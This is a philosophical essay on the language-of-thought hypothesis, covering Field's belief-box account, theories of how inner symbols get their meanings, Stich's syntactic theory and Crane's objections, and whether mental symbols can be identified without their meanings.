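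Field was trying to solve what he called Brentano's problem, after the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that nothing physical is about anything in the way thoughts are. Moran (1996) quotes Field's description of the task as giving a "materialistically adequate account of believing, desiring and so forth". Functionalists already had a promising account of pain, as the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes people pull away. They could not easily give a separate account of this kind for each belief, because the number of possible beliefs is unlimited.

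The formula replaces that endless list with two tasks. One is to describe the role a sentence plays when someone believes* it, which is the same for every sentence. The other is to explain what it is for an inner sentence to mean something. The same account of meaning would then work for other attitudes. Ada wants it to rain if she desires* a sentence that means that it will rain, and she fears that it will rain if she fears* that sentence.

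If storing a sentence is to be a plain causal fact, the description of the belief role must not mention meaning. Reasoning is easy to describe this way: if Ada believes* S and also believes* a sentence of the form "if S then T", she tends to believe* T. Action is harder, because the natural description is that Ada tends to do what would make a desired* sentence true, and "true" is a semantic word. A functionalist can avoid the word by supposing that Ada's brain has a stock of command symbols, each of which produces a certain movement, such as raising her arm. The description then mentions only which commands a given combination of believed* and desired* sentences tends to produce. Some philosophers think that no such description can succeed, because the relation to the sentence is already intentional, but the parts of the role that functionalists usually describe do not obviously require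 this.

The two conditions can also vary independently. When Ada stops believing that the bakery is open and merely hopes so, the meaning stays the same and the box changes. *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription* (Devitt 1990) gives an example in which the box is the same but the meaning differs. Somebody points to a horse and says, "Tom believes that horse is a winner." Tom has never noticed that horse, but he believes that another horse, which looks just like it, is a winner. The report is false only because Tom's inner sentence refers to the other horse. It correctly describes everything in his head that explains what he will do.

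This is the main case for saying that internalisation, on the storage reading, is not a semantic relation. A sentence would be in Ada's belief box the way a book is on a shelf. The book means something, but its meaning is not what puts it there. The case depends on the formula, which needs narrowing slightly. Fodor restricts it to beliefs that play a part in some episode of reasoning or decision, since Ada has stored nothing about elephants on Jupiter. Stich remarks in *A Content Theory of Belief*, another chapter of his 1983 book, that the notion of an internalised sentence token is usually "little more than a metaphor". He suspects that it may amount only to a complex inner state with parts that recur in other beliefs. Even so, being in such a state would still be distinct from what the state means.

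### Which language a thinker thinks in

On the vocabulary reading, Ben has internalised the words of Ada's sentence but does not believe* it. Field's first condition does not explain this, because it is about storing whole sentences as beliefs.

David Lewis treated a language as an abstract object, a function from expressions to meanings. For any set of expressions there are endlessly many such functions, so "whale" means whales in one language and lobsters in another. Something has to make the first language, rather than the second, the one that English speakers speak. Lewis's answer was that they have a convention of using it to communicate. Balcarras, in *What Is It to Have a Language?*, proposes that having a language is knowing how to communicate with it. Neither answer explains what it is to have an inner language such as Mentalese, since nobody communicates in it.

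Schiffer (1994), in *The language-of-thought relation and its implications*, discusses the relation between a thinker and the language of their thoughts. According to Ray (1995), in *Thinking in L*, Schiffer hoped to explain what it is to think in a language, and then to use this to explain what makes a public language the language of a community. Ray argues that this strategy fails. He shows that anyone who thinks in a language, by Schiffer's characterisation, also thinks in infinitely many others that have exactly the same sentence tokens with arbitrarily different meanings.

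A cruder proposal than Schiffer's shows how this can happen. Suppose Ben thinks in a language if its sentences are the ones that pass through his boxes. Then he thinks both in the language in which his whale symbol means whales and in the one in which it means lobsters, because the two languages have the same sentences. We could rule out the lobster language by requiring the symbol to mean in the language what it means for Ben. That requirement is correct, but it repeats Field's second condition.

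A related difficulty affects Noam Chomsky's view that people speak the language they do because they tacitly know its grammar. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, considers the suggestion that this knowledge consists in the brain carrying out certain computations with a certain functional role. He argues that a speaker who meets this standard for one grammar also meets it for many others, which assign different meanings, and even different structures and sounds, to expressions. He concludes that either tacit knowledge of a grammar doesn't determine what a speaker's words mean, or it isn't a functional and computational state. He prefers the first option but says he doesn't know which is right.

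The vocabulary reading therefore covers two facts about Ben. The first is that he has a certain symbol available, so sentences containing it can occur as his beliefs, wishes or suppositions. This can be a plain causal fact, as storage is. The second is that he has a word *for whales*, which is a semantic fact because it consists partly in what the symbol refers to. A defender of Field can accept both and say that to have a word for whales is just to have the symbol and for the symbol to mean what it does. Nothing else is needed, provided that someone can explain the meaning.

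### Who reads the inner sentences?

According to an old objection, an inner language can't explain understanding because somebody would have to understand the inner language. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Simon Blackburn, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To understand a word, a person has to represent what it denotes.
2. Ada represents that the English word "whale" denotes whales by using words of her inner language.
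3. She has to understand those inner words as well.
4. So she needs another inner language in which to represent what they denote, a third for the second, and so on without end.

Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier made similar arguments about other subjects. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the idea that to act intelligently is first to think about how to act and then to do it. A person can do that thinking intelligently or stupidly, so on this view it would need earlier thinking to guide it. Wittgenstein wrote about rules and signs. A traveller can take a signpost as pointing along the finger or back towards the post. A notice that explains the signpost is another sign, which the traveller can also misread.

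Fodor replied that people use inner sentences but do not read them. He compared the mind to a computer. Programmers write in a language that suits them, and other software translates the program into the machine's own code. Nothing translates the machine code, because engineers have built the circuits so that each instruction directly produces its effect. On this view, the first premise is true of English words at most. Ada hears English and has to work out what it means. Her working out consists of inner sentences, which she doesn't hear or inspect.

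Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes the contrast as one between inherited and autonomous meaning. Words on a page have inherited meaning, because a reader has to translate them, or at least transcribe them, into the language of thought. Some representations in the brain have autonomous meaning, which requires no translation, so the regress of translations stops with them.

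This also deals with Ryle's argument, because the brain can pass from "P and Q" to "P" without first consulting a rule about "and". It even matches part of Wittgenstein's conclusion, that there has to be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis (1997) add that the regress objection rests on a mistake about the theory's purpose. Besides explaining how people understand English, sententialists want to explain systematicity and reasoning, and an inner language could explain these even if the meaning of its own symbols remained a mystery.

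If Ada doesn't interpret her inner words, it is natural to say that she "understands" them in that she uses them in ways that fit their meanings. For example, she infers "P" from "P and Q", which is right if the symbol joining P and Q means "and" but wrong if it means "or". But we can check whether her use fits a symbol's meaning only if the symbol already has one. When Ada infers "That is a mammal" from "That is a W", the inference is good if W means whales, but equally good if W means dolphins. Fodor's reply shows that nobody has to give W its meaning by reading it, but it does not explain why W means whales.

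### Where inner words could get their meanings

David Papineau asks in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* how someone's belief about the capital of Peru can represent anything if it is only an arrangement of neurons. The inner-language theory leaves less to explain. A language with 100 names and 50 simple predicates has 5,000 sentences that apply one predicate to one name. We can explain what all 5,000 mean by explaining what the 150 words refer to and how the truth of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain the words' reference by their causes, their biological functions or their roles in thinking.

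According to causal theories, Ben's inner symbol W refers to whales because whales cause him to use it. The main difficulty is explaining how he could use it in error. One foggy day Ben sees an upturned boat and thinks "That's a W". If W refers to whatever causes it, it refers to both whales and upturned boats seen in fog, so Ben has made no mistake. A causal theorist must find some difference between the causes that fix the meaning and those that produce errors. Fodor suggested that the causes that produce errors depend on the ones that fix the meaning. Upturned boats would not make Ben use W if whales did not, but whales would still make him use it if upturned boats did not. This correctly counts Ben's thought as a mistake, but it is hard to say why the dependence should run in that direction unless W already means whales.

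Teleological theories begin with error instead. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others try to explain meaning in the same way, since a representation can also have a function that it fails to perform. The standard difficulty is the case of the frog, which snaps at small dark things moving past it. The brain state that triggers the snap might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that something small and dark is moving. These went together where frogs evolved, so the history of selection does not seem to settle which of them the state means. Recent concepts are also a problem, since natural selection has had no time to produce a symbol with the function of representing carburettors. Defenders can appeal to learning, but they must then explain the functions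 that learning creates.

Functional-role theories explain a symbol's meaning by its role in thinking. This works best for logical words. If Ada infers a sentence joining "P" and "Q" from the two together, and infers either one from the joined sentence, the symbol that joins them is an excellent candidate for meaning "and". With "whale", it is harder to decide how much of the role counts. Ada infers "mammal" from "whale", and Ben infers "fish". If every inference counts, their whale symbols differ in meaning, and Ben isn't contradicting Ada when he says that whales are fish. Devitt thinks that only part of a symbol's role matters, and calls the view that all of it does "implausible, underargued, and false". But nobody has found a generally accepted way to decide which inferences count.

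A thought's role in thinking also does not seem to determine what it refers to. If Ada and Ben each think "I am about to be run over", each of them jumps aside. The thoughts play the same role in each head, but one is about Ada and the other is about Ben. Block imagines a teenager on Earth whose hero is Michael Jackson, and her exact double on a distant planet just like ours, whose hero is that planet's Jackson. Their heads are the same inside, but if the distant Jackson can't dance and uses a stuntman, the thought "Michael Jackson struts" is true on Earth and false there. Block calls what the two girls share narrow meaning, and he thinks functional role can explain it. Wide meaning includes who or what the thought is about, and the theory has to appeal to things outside the head to explain that.

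### Shuffling the references

The doubles differ because their surroundings differ. A more abstract argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in 1981, shows that even for one thinker in one world, the relations among sentences do not determine what their terms refer to.

Suppose a world contains only Moby Dick (*a*), a second whale (*b*) and a lobster (*c*). Ada's inner language has two names, m and n, and a predicate, W. m refers to *a*, n refers to *c*, and W applies to the whales, *a* and *b*. So "Wm" is true and "Wn" is false.

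Now change what every word refers to, by replacing *a* with *b*, *b* with *c*, and *c* with *a* throughout.

| | Before the shuffle | After the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| m refers to | *a* | *b* |
| n refers to | *c* | *a* |
| W applies to | *a* and *b* | *b* and *c* |
| "Wm" | true | true |
| "Wn" | false | false |

After the shuffle, m refers to the second whale, n refers to Moby Dick, and W applies to the second whale and the lobster. Every word refers to something different, but both sentences keep their truth values. This holds for any such shuffle, because the same exchange changes both what the names refer to and what the predicate applies to. The predicate therefore applies to a name's new referent exactly when it applied to the old referent before the shuffle.

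More complicated sentences also keep their truth values. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on whether its component sentences are true. "Something is W" stays true and "Everything is W" stays false, because the shuffle neither adds nor removes any of the three things. Sentences about relations keep their truth values if the shuffle replaces both members of each pair. "Larger than" applied to *a* and *c*, in that order, before the shuffle and applies to *b* and *a* after it, so "m is larger than n" remains true. Every inference that preserved truth still does, and no inner sentence has moved from one box to another.

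We can interpret the shuffled W so that differences in the facts would not reveal the shuffle. Before the shuffle, W meant "is a whale". Afterwards, let it mean "is what the shuffle puts in place of a whale". "Wm" then attributes this property to *b*, which has it exactly when *a* is a whale, so the sentence is true in the same possible circumstances on either interpretation. Stalnaker identifies what Ada believes by the set of possible worlds that fit it, so for him both interpretations give her the same belief. A sententialist who wants Ada's inner names to refer to particular things has a harder time, because connecting whole sentences with the circumstances in which they are true does not connect m with Moby Dick.

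Something has to connect individual words with individual things. An obvious candidate is causation. Moby Dick has helped cause Ada's uses of m, perhaps because she once saw him, and the second whale has not. Putnam objected that "cause" is just another word we could reinterpret. But a causal theory requires that Moby Dick *be* a cause of Ada's uses of m, not that some sentence about causes come out true, and reinterpreting the word "cause" doesn't change what caused what. The permutation argument thus works against theories that use only the roles of sentences. Causal and teleological theories escape it, as do functional-role theories that include a symbol's connections with the outside world, though all of them still have the difficulties about error or function.

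No solution to these difficulties is generally accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, efforts to explain meaning in non-semantic terms declined in the 2000s, and Tyler Burge has called the current proposals hopeless. The encyclopedia also notes that the inner-language theory contributes little to the hardest part of this task. Causes and functions could give meaning to brain states of any format, so most of the explanation would be the same if Ada thought in maps.

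None of this makes storage a semantic relation. If Burge is right and nobody can ever reduce meaning to anything else, Field's hope for a complete physical account of belief would fail at the second condition, but Ada could still have a sentence in her belief box in a purely causal sense.

### Stich's challenge

If the first condition is so independent of meaning, psychologists might do without the second. Stich argued for this in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the book that contains his chapters on belief. Fodor had explained reasoning by supposing that mental processes respond only to the form of inner sentences. Stich accepted this as an account of how a mature psychology would work and drew a different conclusion:

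1. Psychology should explain how inner states lead to one another and to behaviour.
2. If Fodor is right, an inner sentence's effects depend on its form and not on its meaning.
3. So psychologists can state their laws in terms of form, and mentioning meaning adds nothing to the explanation.

Stich called the resulting view the syntactic theory of the mind. It keeps something like believing* and drops "means that". A psychologist who held it would say that Ada has one string of symbols in one store and another in a second, and that together they cause her to reach for an umbrella. The strings would be like pieces in a board game, which move by definite rules but represent nothing.

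Stich's account of ordinary belief reports also gave him a positive reason for preferring this. In *A Content Theory of Belief* he proposes that someone who says "Ben believes that whales are fish" is comparing Ben's state with one of their own. The speaker is claiming that Ben is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would typically lie behind the speaker's sincerely saying "Whales are fish". Stich then treats sameness of content as similarity, which depends on what the states refer to, how they interact with other states, and which other beliefs surround them. This makes reports hard to apply to people who are very unlike the speaker.

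Stich's example is Mrs T, an elderly woman who had lost much of her memory. She could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but when someone asked whether McKinley was dead, she did not know. It is hard to say whether she believed he had been assassinated. Stich thinks a syntactic psychologist can explain what she could and couldn't say without answering that question, because she still had the old sentence stored but had lost the others that used to combine with it.

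The case of Mrs T concerns only one use of meaning, however. Egan (1989) denies that syntactic theories capture psychological generalisations that content-based theories miss, and argues that syntactic theories seem unable to explain many regularities in behaviour that content-based theories explain easily. Three people might run out of a building because they think it is on fire, one having smelled smoke, another having heard an alarm and the third having read a message in Korean. If their inner symbols differ in form, what they share is the belief that the building is on fire. Stich could say that they share a functional role and not a meaning, but then he must decide how similar two roles have to be to count as the same, which is close to the difficulty he finds in ordinary reports of belief.

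Devitt objects that form alone is not enough to explain even a single person's behavior. He uses "syntactic" only for the properties a symbol has through its relations to other symbols. To explain why Ada takes an umbrella, a psychologist also needs to know how the sight of rain affects her symbols. This is a good objection to a theory that considers only relations among inner symbols, but Stich's theory can include links with the senses as long as it describes the stimuli in physical terms. It would still not cover reference or truth.

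Truth seems to matter most for explaining why actions succeed. The form of Ada's inner sentences may explain why she reaches for the hook by the door, but not why she ends up with an umbrella, since she would have reached for the hook anyway if Ben had borrowed it. She gets the umbrella because her belief that it was on the hook is true. Field, however, thought that truth was useful chiefly because people learn about the world from one another's beliefs. Someone who finds out only that a forecaster has string 4,071 in her belief box has learned nothing about the weather. But if the string means that it will rain tomorrow, and the forecaster's beliefs about such things are usually true, the fact that she has it there is a reason to take an umbrella.

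A follower of Stich can reply that neither of these is a question for psychology. Ada finds the umbrella partly because of Ben, and people are interested in a forecaster's beliefs because they are interested in rain. This reply seems fair for a narrow science of what goes on inside people, but it is less plausible for psychology as it is practiced, since psychologists who study memory or perception constantly ask whether their subjects got things right.

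The second premise of Stich's argument is also open to question. In a later note, Stich says that neither Fodor's account nor his own syntactic one fits comfortably with neural network models. If Piccinini is right that neural computation depends on more than form, then form does not account for all the causation, though it wouldn't follow that meaning accounts for the rest. Tim Crane raises the deeper objection that no one could identify the symbols by their form without relying on what they mean.

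## Whether inner symbols can be identified without their meanings

Field's first condition for belief, that Ada has a certain sentence in her belief box, doesn't depend on meaning only if we can identify the sentence without mentioning what it means. This is easy with books, since someone who can't read Korean can still check whether two pages have the same characters. Brains contain no printed characters, so it is not obvious what to check instead.

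### Crane's dilemma

Crane (1990) argues against Stich's syntactic theory of the mind in *The Language of Thought: No Syntax Without Semantics*, claiming that grammar without meaning is impossible.

Crane agrees with Fodor and Stich that inner sentences have their effects through their own physical properties, which Fodor calls their shapes. He even thinks shape is a better guide to grammar inside the head than outside it. The English sentence "Flying planes can be dangerous" has one shape but two grammatical structures, and we resolve the ambiguity by saying which thought the speaker had. A thought can't be ambiguous in this way, because there is no deeper level of thought to resolve it. So if two of Ada's inner sentences differ in grammar, they must also differ in shape.

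But many physical differences have nothing to do with grammar. A pattern of activity in Ada's brain has a temperature and a chemical make-up, which may matter no more than the colour of the ink matters to a printed word. Fodor once said that being syntactic is a way of not being semantic. Crane points out that there are many other ways of not being semantic, such as having a certain chemical composition. He wants to know which physical properties make up a symbol's grammatical form, and argues like this:

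1. Fodor can say that they are the properties through which the symbol affects reasoning and intentional action. This answer relies on content, because we identify reasoning and intentional action by what people think and want.
2. Stich can't give this answer, because his inner language has no content. He must either copy our ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs and desires and leave out the content, or start afresh.
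3. If he copies them, content comes back in with the actions he has to explain.
4. If he starts afresh, he will find causes and effects but no reason to call any of them grammatical.
5. So if there is an inner language, its sentences have meanings as well as grammar.

Crane shows how content comes back in by listing ways to greet a friend, such as waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These have little in common physically, but they are all greetings because thoughts with some of the same content cause them. An irritated punch is a different action, even if the arm moves in the same way. Stich has to identify his inner strings by the behaviour they cause, and if he counts all the greetings as one kind of behaviour, he has already sorted behaviour by content. Crane concedes that his argument fails if Stich tries to explain only bodily movements,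 but Stich would then have to stop claiming that his theory can do everything that belief-desire explanations can.

Crane illustrates starting afresh with a railway. A train is the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street because of its place in the timetable, not because of how it looks. It would be absurd to conclude that the railway has a grammar, even though someone could call engines and carriages the basic symbols, call a train "well-formed" if it has an engine and at least one carriage, and work out the rules by watching the stations. Crane thinks it is just as empty to call Stich's symbols grammatical if Stich defines them only by their place in a network of causes.

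This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Stich can require more than a timetable without mentioning meaning. The signals treat a train the same way whatever order its carriages are in, but a goods yard could have points that respond to the order of the wagons. Whenever a train arrived with a red wagon somewhere in the middle, the yard would swap the wagons in front of the red one with those behind it, even if that combination of wagons had never arrived before. The wagons can be recombined, and what the yard does depends on their arrangement, which is much of what Fodor wanted from inner sentences when he explained reasoning. The yard seems to process strings of wagons by their form, although the wagons don't mean anything.

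Crane says we probably understand the "grammar" of meaningless systems invented to pass the time only by thinking of those systems as if they were languages. He could say the same about the yard. People may well arrive at the idea of processing by form in this way, but the wagons would leave in the same order even if nobody had ever had that idea.

### Conventions and observers

The mark P is the sixteenth letter of the English alphabet and the seventeenth of the Greek one. Nothing in the ink settles which letter it is, because that depends on the conventions the writer is following. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, holds that convention is essential to symbols in this way, even apart from what they mean. His argument against the inner-language theory goes roughly like this:

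1. A mark is a letter, word or sentence only because people have conventions for using it or intend to use it in a certain way.
2. Nobody has conventions for using brain states.
3. So brain states are not symbols in the sense in which letters and words are.
4. If "symbol" has a different sense when we apply it to brains, we can't assume that brain states have meanings just because ordinary symbols do.
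5. So calling brain states symbols does not explain how they can be about anything.

Conventions also depend on what people believe and intend, so explaining belief by appealing to conventions would be circular. Crane similarly says that people don't use inner symbols intentionally, so these symbols can't have their meanings by convention. But he concludes only that they must get their meanings in some other way.

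Even if Horst is right, that doesn't refute Field's account. Field needs inner sentences to have repeatable parts in a certain arrangement, and to have effects that depend on the parts and their arrangement. A brain could meet these requirements without relying on anyone's conventions. Field never supposed that calling something a sentence explained what it meant. Horst also denies that research in cognitive science depends on the philosophical claims he rejects.

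In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle made the stronger claim that nobody could *discover* that a physical object contains symbols, because its states count as 0s and 1s only for an observer who treats them that way. For example, he said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the program's steps.

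The wall is not a convincing example, because a real word processor would have gone into a different state if its user had pressed a different key, and nothing like this is true of a pattern someone picks out among a wall's molecules. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought symbols would still depend on an observer, because "symbol" is not a concept in physics. But "predator" is not a concept in physics either, and foxes hunted rabbits before anyone existed to classify them as predators.

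### AND or OR?

A simple electronic device is a better example for Searle. It has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Suppose one engineer writes 1 for high and 0 for low, and another does the opposite.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
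| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

With the first engineer's labels, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. With the second engineer's labels, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

The engineers agree about what the device does. Suppose it controls a safe with two keys. Turning a key makes one of the inputs high, and a high output opens the door. One engineer says that the door opens if someone has turned the left key *and* the right key. The other says that the door stays shut if the left key *or* the right key is still in its starting position.

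Searle is therefore right that the voltages alone don't determine which function the device computes. But both engineers had to tell high voltages from low ones before they could write down any digits, and they could do that with a voltmeter. The distinction isn't arbitrary, because the circuit responds the same way to 4.2 and 4.6 volts but differently to 0.3 volts.

The philosopher Oron Shagrir has described a more difficult case, in which it also seems to be up to us which voltages count as the same symbol. His device has three ranges of voltage. The output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and in between in all other cases. There are two ways to reduce the three ranges to two digits:

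- Write 1 for anything above 5 volts and 0 for the rest. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND.
- Write 0 for anything below 2.5 volts and 1 for the rest. The output is then 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device computes OR.

The schemes differ over whether 3 volts is the same symbol as 6 volts or as 1 volt. This difference does not come from swapping the labels, because both schemes count 6 volts as a 1.

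The rest of the circuit may settle this. If the next component responds only to whether a voltage is above 5 volts, it responds the same way to 1 volt and 3 volts, and there are just two symbols. If other components respond to both thresholds, there are three symbols, and each scheme leaves out one of the differences between them. In either case, we can identify the symbols from the wiring without knowing what the voltages mean.

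### The same symbol in one head

Fodor proposed a similar test for inner symbols in 1994, which Aydede (2000) describes in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*. Two input tokens are of the same type if, whatever operation the machine is carrying out, either would leave it in exactly the same state. Suppose Ada's whale symbol occurs twice in her thinking. If swapping the two tokens would change nothing that happens next, they are tokens of one symbol. If her lobster symbol replaced one of them, she would draw different conclusions, so the lobster symbol is of another type. The test doesn't refer to what the symbols mean. It also doesn't require the two whale tokens to be physically alike, provided that Ada's brain treats them alike.

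Field's formula seems to need nothing more. As Aydede explains, the formula implies that two people share a belief if each has *some* sentence in their belief box and the two sentences mean the same. The sentences can be as different as the English and Korean words for "whale".

### The same symbol in two heads

But shared meaning is not always enough to explain what people do. Aydede's example is that people who believe Superman is nearby tend to feel safer. We can't replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in this generalisation, although they are the same man. Whatever in people's heads explains why they feel safer can't be just a symbol that refers to him, because people who know him only as Clark Kent have one of those too. To state the generalisation in terms of inner symbols, a psychologist needs to pick out the Superman symbols in many different heads.

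Physical form doesn't help identify inner symbols without their meanings. Aydede thinks it extremely unlikely that two people who believe that snow is white have physically matching tokens in their heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody now defends sorting inner symbols by neural type, mainly because creatures with very different brains, or no brains at all, might have the same thoughts.

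Another option is to identify a symbol by its role in thinking. Schneider (2009), in *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room*, complains that defenders of an inner language have yet to give a plausible account of what a symbol is. She proposes that a symbol's type depends on its whole role in the algorithms that the brain runs. Schneider and Katz (2011), in *Rethinking the language of thought*, summarise three arguments for this view. The first is that the classical view of computation already requires us to sort basic symbols this way, and the second is that thinking would not otherwise count as processing symbols. The third is that with any looser criterion, psychologists' explanations would be incomplete or their generalisations would have counterexamples. For example, suppose psychologists treat two tokens as the same symbol although only one of them leads to a particular inference. The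 difference will eventually affect what somebody does, and a law about the symbol will be true of one person and false of another.

Classifying symbols by their total role separates the Superman symbol from the Clark Kent symbol, but it also separates nearly all other symbols. Ada and Ben draw different conclusions from "whale", so their whale symbols are of different types. Even two zoologists who agree about everything in the textbooks would have different whale symbols if whales reminded only one of them of a holiday in Norway. In practice, no two people would share a symbol, so a law about a symbol would cover only one person.

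The Brains Blog's *On Individuating LOT Symbols* reports Schneider's reply that psychologists also have laws about what thoughts refer to, and that these laws don't require people to share symbols. Her reply works for the law that thirsty people who think there is water nearby tend to go and find it, but not for the crowd, because a law about everyone who thinks that this particular man is nearby would be false.

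Fodor's test can't be extended to two people either. We would have to ask whether Ben's brain would treat his token exactly as Ada's brain treats hers. Aydede points out that it would only if the two brains had the same architecture, ran the same program and perhaps even stored the same information. So the test would count their symbols as the same only if Ben were nearly a copy of Ada.

A possible compromise is to count only some of a symbol's uses. As with theories of meaning, this works well for "and" but is harder for other words. A general rule, such as inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", applies to all sentences and so can't distinguish one noun from another. Particular inferences, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried", can. According to Aydede, nearly everyone must share these inferences, there must be enough of them to give each word its own role, and they must hold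 by something like a law of psychology, not just because people happen to agree.

Meeting all these conditions at once is very hard. Even inferences that look safe can be missing. Aydede repeats Fodor's example of ancient Greeks who didn't infer "celestial object" from "star", because they took the stars for holes in the heavens with a fire shining through. Stich's Mrs T had lost the inference from "assassinated" to "dead", which looks even safer. The safest inferences are also too few to tell some symbols apart, since "whale" and "seal" both lead to "animal". If we add the inference from "whale" to "blowhole" to distinguish them, a child who has seen whales only in a picture book may not have the symbol.

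This is a problem for both Stich and Fodor, who sorted inner symbols by their roles. Stich objected that content depends on too many of the believer's other beliefs, and Fodor rejected functional-role theories of meaning largely for the same reason. Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that the same difficulty arises whether we use roles to identify what a symbol means or which symbol it is. He is right, since calling the roles syntactic doesn't make Ada's and Ben's inferences any more alike.

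If we sort symbols by what they refer to, people can easily share them. Ada, Ben and the Korean zoologist all have a whale symbol, however differently they use it. But this gives up the non-semantic account, and it is also too coarse. Ada would have only one symbol for Hesperus and Phosphorus. Oedipus would have only one symbol for his mother and Jocasta, so we couldn't explain why he sought to marry Jocasta while wishing not to marry his mother. We could also consider the way someone thinks of a thing, but then we would have to say when two people think of it in the same way. The obvious answer is that they do when their symbols for it have the same role.

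Some philosophers willingly accept a semantic criterion for identifying inner symbols. They think an inner word that refers to whales does so by nature, so a symbol that did not refer to whales would be a different word. William of Ockham held something like this, and Michael Rescorla defends it for at least some mental representations. Critics object that only magic could tie a symbol to whales by nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge answers that a type is only a way of classifying tokens, and there is nothing magical about classifying them partly by what they refer to.

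This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether internalisation is semantic. A museum may sort its coins by value or by metal. If it sorts them by value, a coin's type depends on people's conventions, but a silver coin is still made of silver. Similarly, if we sort Ada's tokens by reference, it is a semantic fact that she has the whale symbol, but the token in her head may still have a form that we could identify without knowing what it refers to.

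### Finding a symbol and there being one

Psychologists would almost certainly need meanings to *find* inner symbols. Under one of Aydede's sample laws, people who come to have the inner counterpart of "x is a bachelor" in their belief box also come to have that of "x is unmarried". He needs the English words because at the start of an investigation there is no other way to specify the symbols. He admits that this is a point about how scientists arrive at a theory.

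Scholars have sometimes identified grammatical patterns in a language without knowing what its words meant. In the 1940s Alice Kober worked out that words in Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece, had changing grammatical endings, although no one could read the script until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Crane could accept this example, because he distinguishes two kinds of independence. Syntax is *descriptively* independent of semantics if we can describe a language's grammar without mentioning its meanings. It is *conceptually* independent if there could be a language with a grammar but no meanings. Linear B illustrates only descriptive independence, since its words did have meanings. Crane says that Chomsky's proposal to treat grammar as a system with its own principles also involves only descriptive independence.

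Crane asks what entitles Stich to think there are any strings, not just how he would find them, if the actions they explain have nothing in common except the content of their causes. This is a strong objection to Stich, who wanted to do without content altogether. It has less force against Field, because on his view Ada's inner sentences have meanings. Field can use those meanings to find the sentences and to decide which of her actions belong together, and still maintain that each sentence's form does not depend on its meaning.

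Donald Davidson invented a case that helps to test this. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person, in this case Ada. According to many teleological theories, the copy's brain states at first mean nothing, because no history of selection or learning has given them functions. But they pass Fodor's test exactly as Ada's do, because they affect one another in the same ways. Anyone who accepts such a theory should therefore agree that the copy's belief box contains everything in Ada's except the meanings.

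Crane would probably say instead that the copy already believes that whales are mammals, because he thinks that thoughts can't differ in content unless they also differ in form. But even if he is right that every copy of Ada's inner sentences would share their meanings, it doesn't follow that a sentence's form consists in its meaning.

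## Taking public words into thought

The copy of Ada that the lightning made has never heard anyone speak, but Ada learned the word "whale" from people who already used it to mean whales. If she now thinks with that word, its meaning may have come with it, and taking the word into thought would involve meaning from the start. Or perhaps she only linked the word to an inner symbol she already had, in which case she gained a way to express her thoughts but no new means of thinking.

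### Speech as the model for thought

When Ben says "It's raining", he expresses a thought he could have had in silence. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars accepted that speech depends on thought in this way, but argued that our *understanding* of thoughts starts from speech.

Sellars explained this with a story that Rosenthal (2025) retells and defends in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*. In the story, our ancestors have thoughts but are not aware of having any. They understand one another because they can tell what a remark means from how it fits with other remarks, the speaker's behavior and their surroundings. But they can't explain why people make the remarks they do, so they suppose that something inside the speaker causes each remark, and they describe this cause using the remark's meaning. For example, they suppose that an it's-raining state causes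 someone to say "It's raining." They now have the concept of a thought, which they can apply to people who are silent.

Thoughts cause speech and therefore come first in the order of being, but speech comes first in the order of knowing. John Searle held instead that we can understand what it is for speech to mean something only by understanding what it is for thoughts to be about something. David Rosenthal replies that this confuses what a thought is with how we find out about it. He also denies that people could get the concept of a thought just by noticing their own thoughts, because being aware of a thought *as* the thought that it is raining already requires concepts for describing thoughts.

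If Sellars is right, philosophers would naturally find the idea of inner sentences appealing, even if there are none. The ancestors transfer only two features of speech to the inner states: what a remark means, and whether it is an assertion, a wish or something else. They leave out the sound, and nothing in the story requires them to include the words, so an it's-raining state could be part of a map rather than a sentence.

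Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, objects that Sellars models thoughts only on speech people direct at themselves and so neglects conversation. This matters for internalisation because children learn their words in conversation.

### Thinking in the language one speaks

According to Harman, learning a language is learning to think in it. A child who learns "whale" gets a new symbol for thinking, which she can also say aloud. When Ada hears "Whales are mammals", she normally does not need to translate it, because she can use that same sentence, with its grammatical structure, in her own thinking.

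Fodor thought that a child learning a word pairs it with a Mentalese symbol she already has, because she would need that symbol to form a hypothesis about what the word applies to. A follower of Harman can deny that she needs a hypothesis. She might learn to think with the word by practice, using it as others do and changing her use when they correct her. But Fodor would ask what she was thinking during the practice, before the word meant anything to her.

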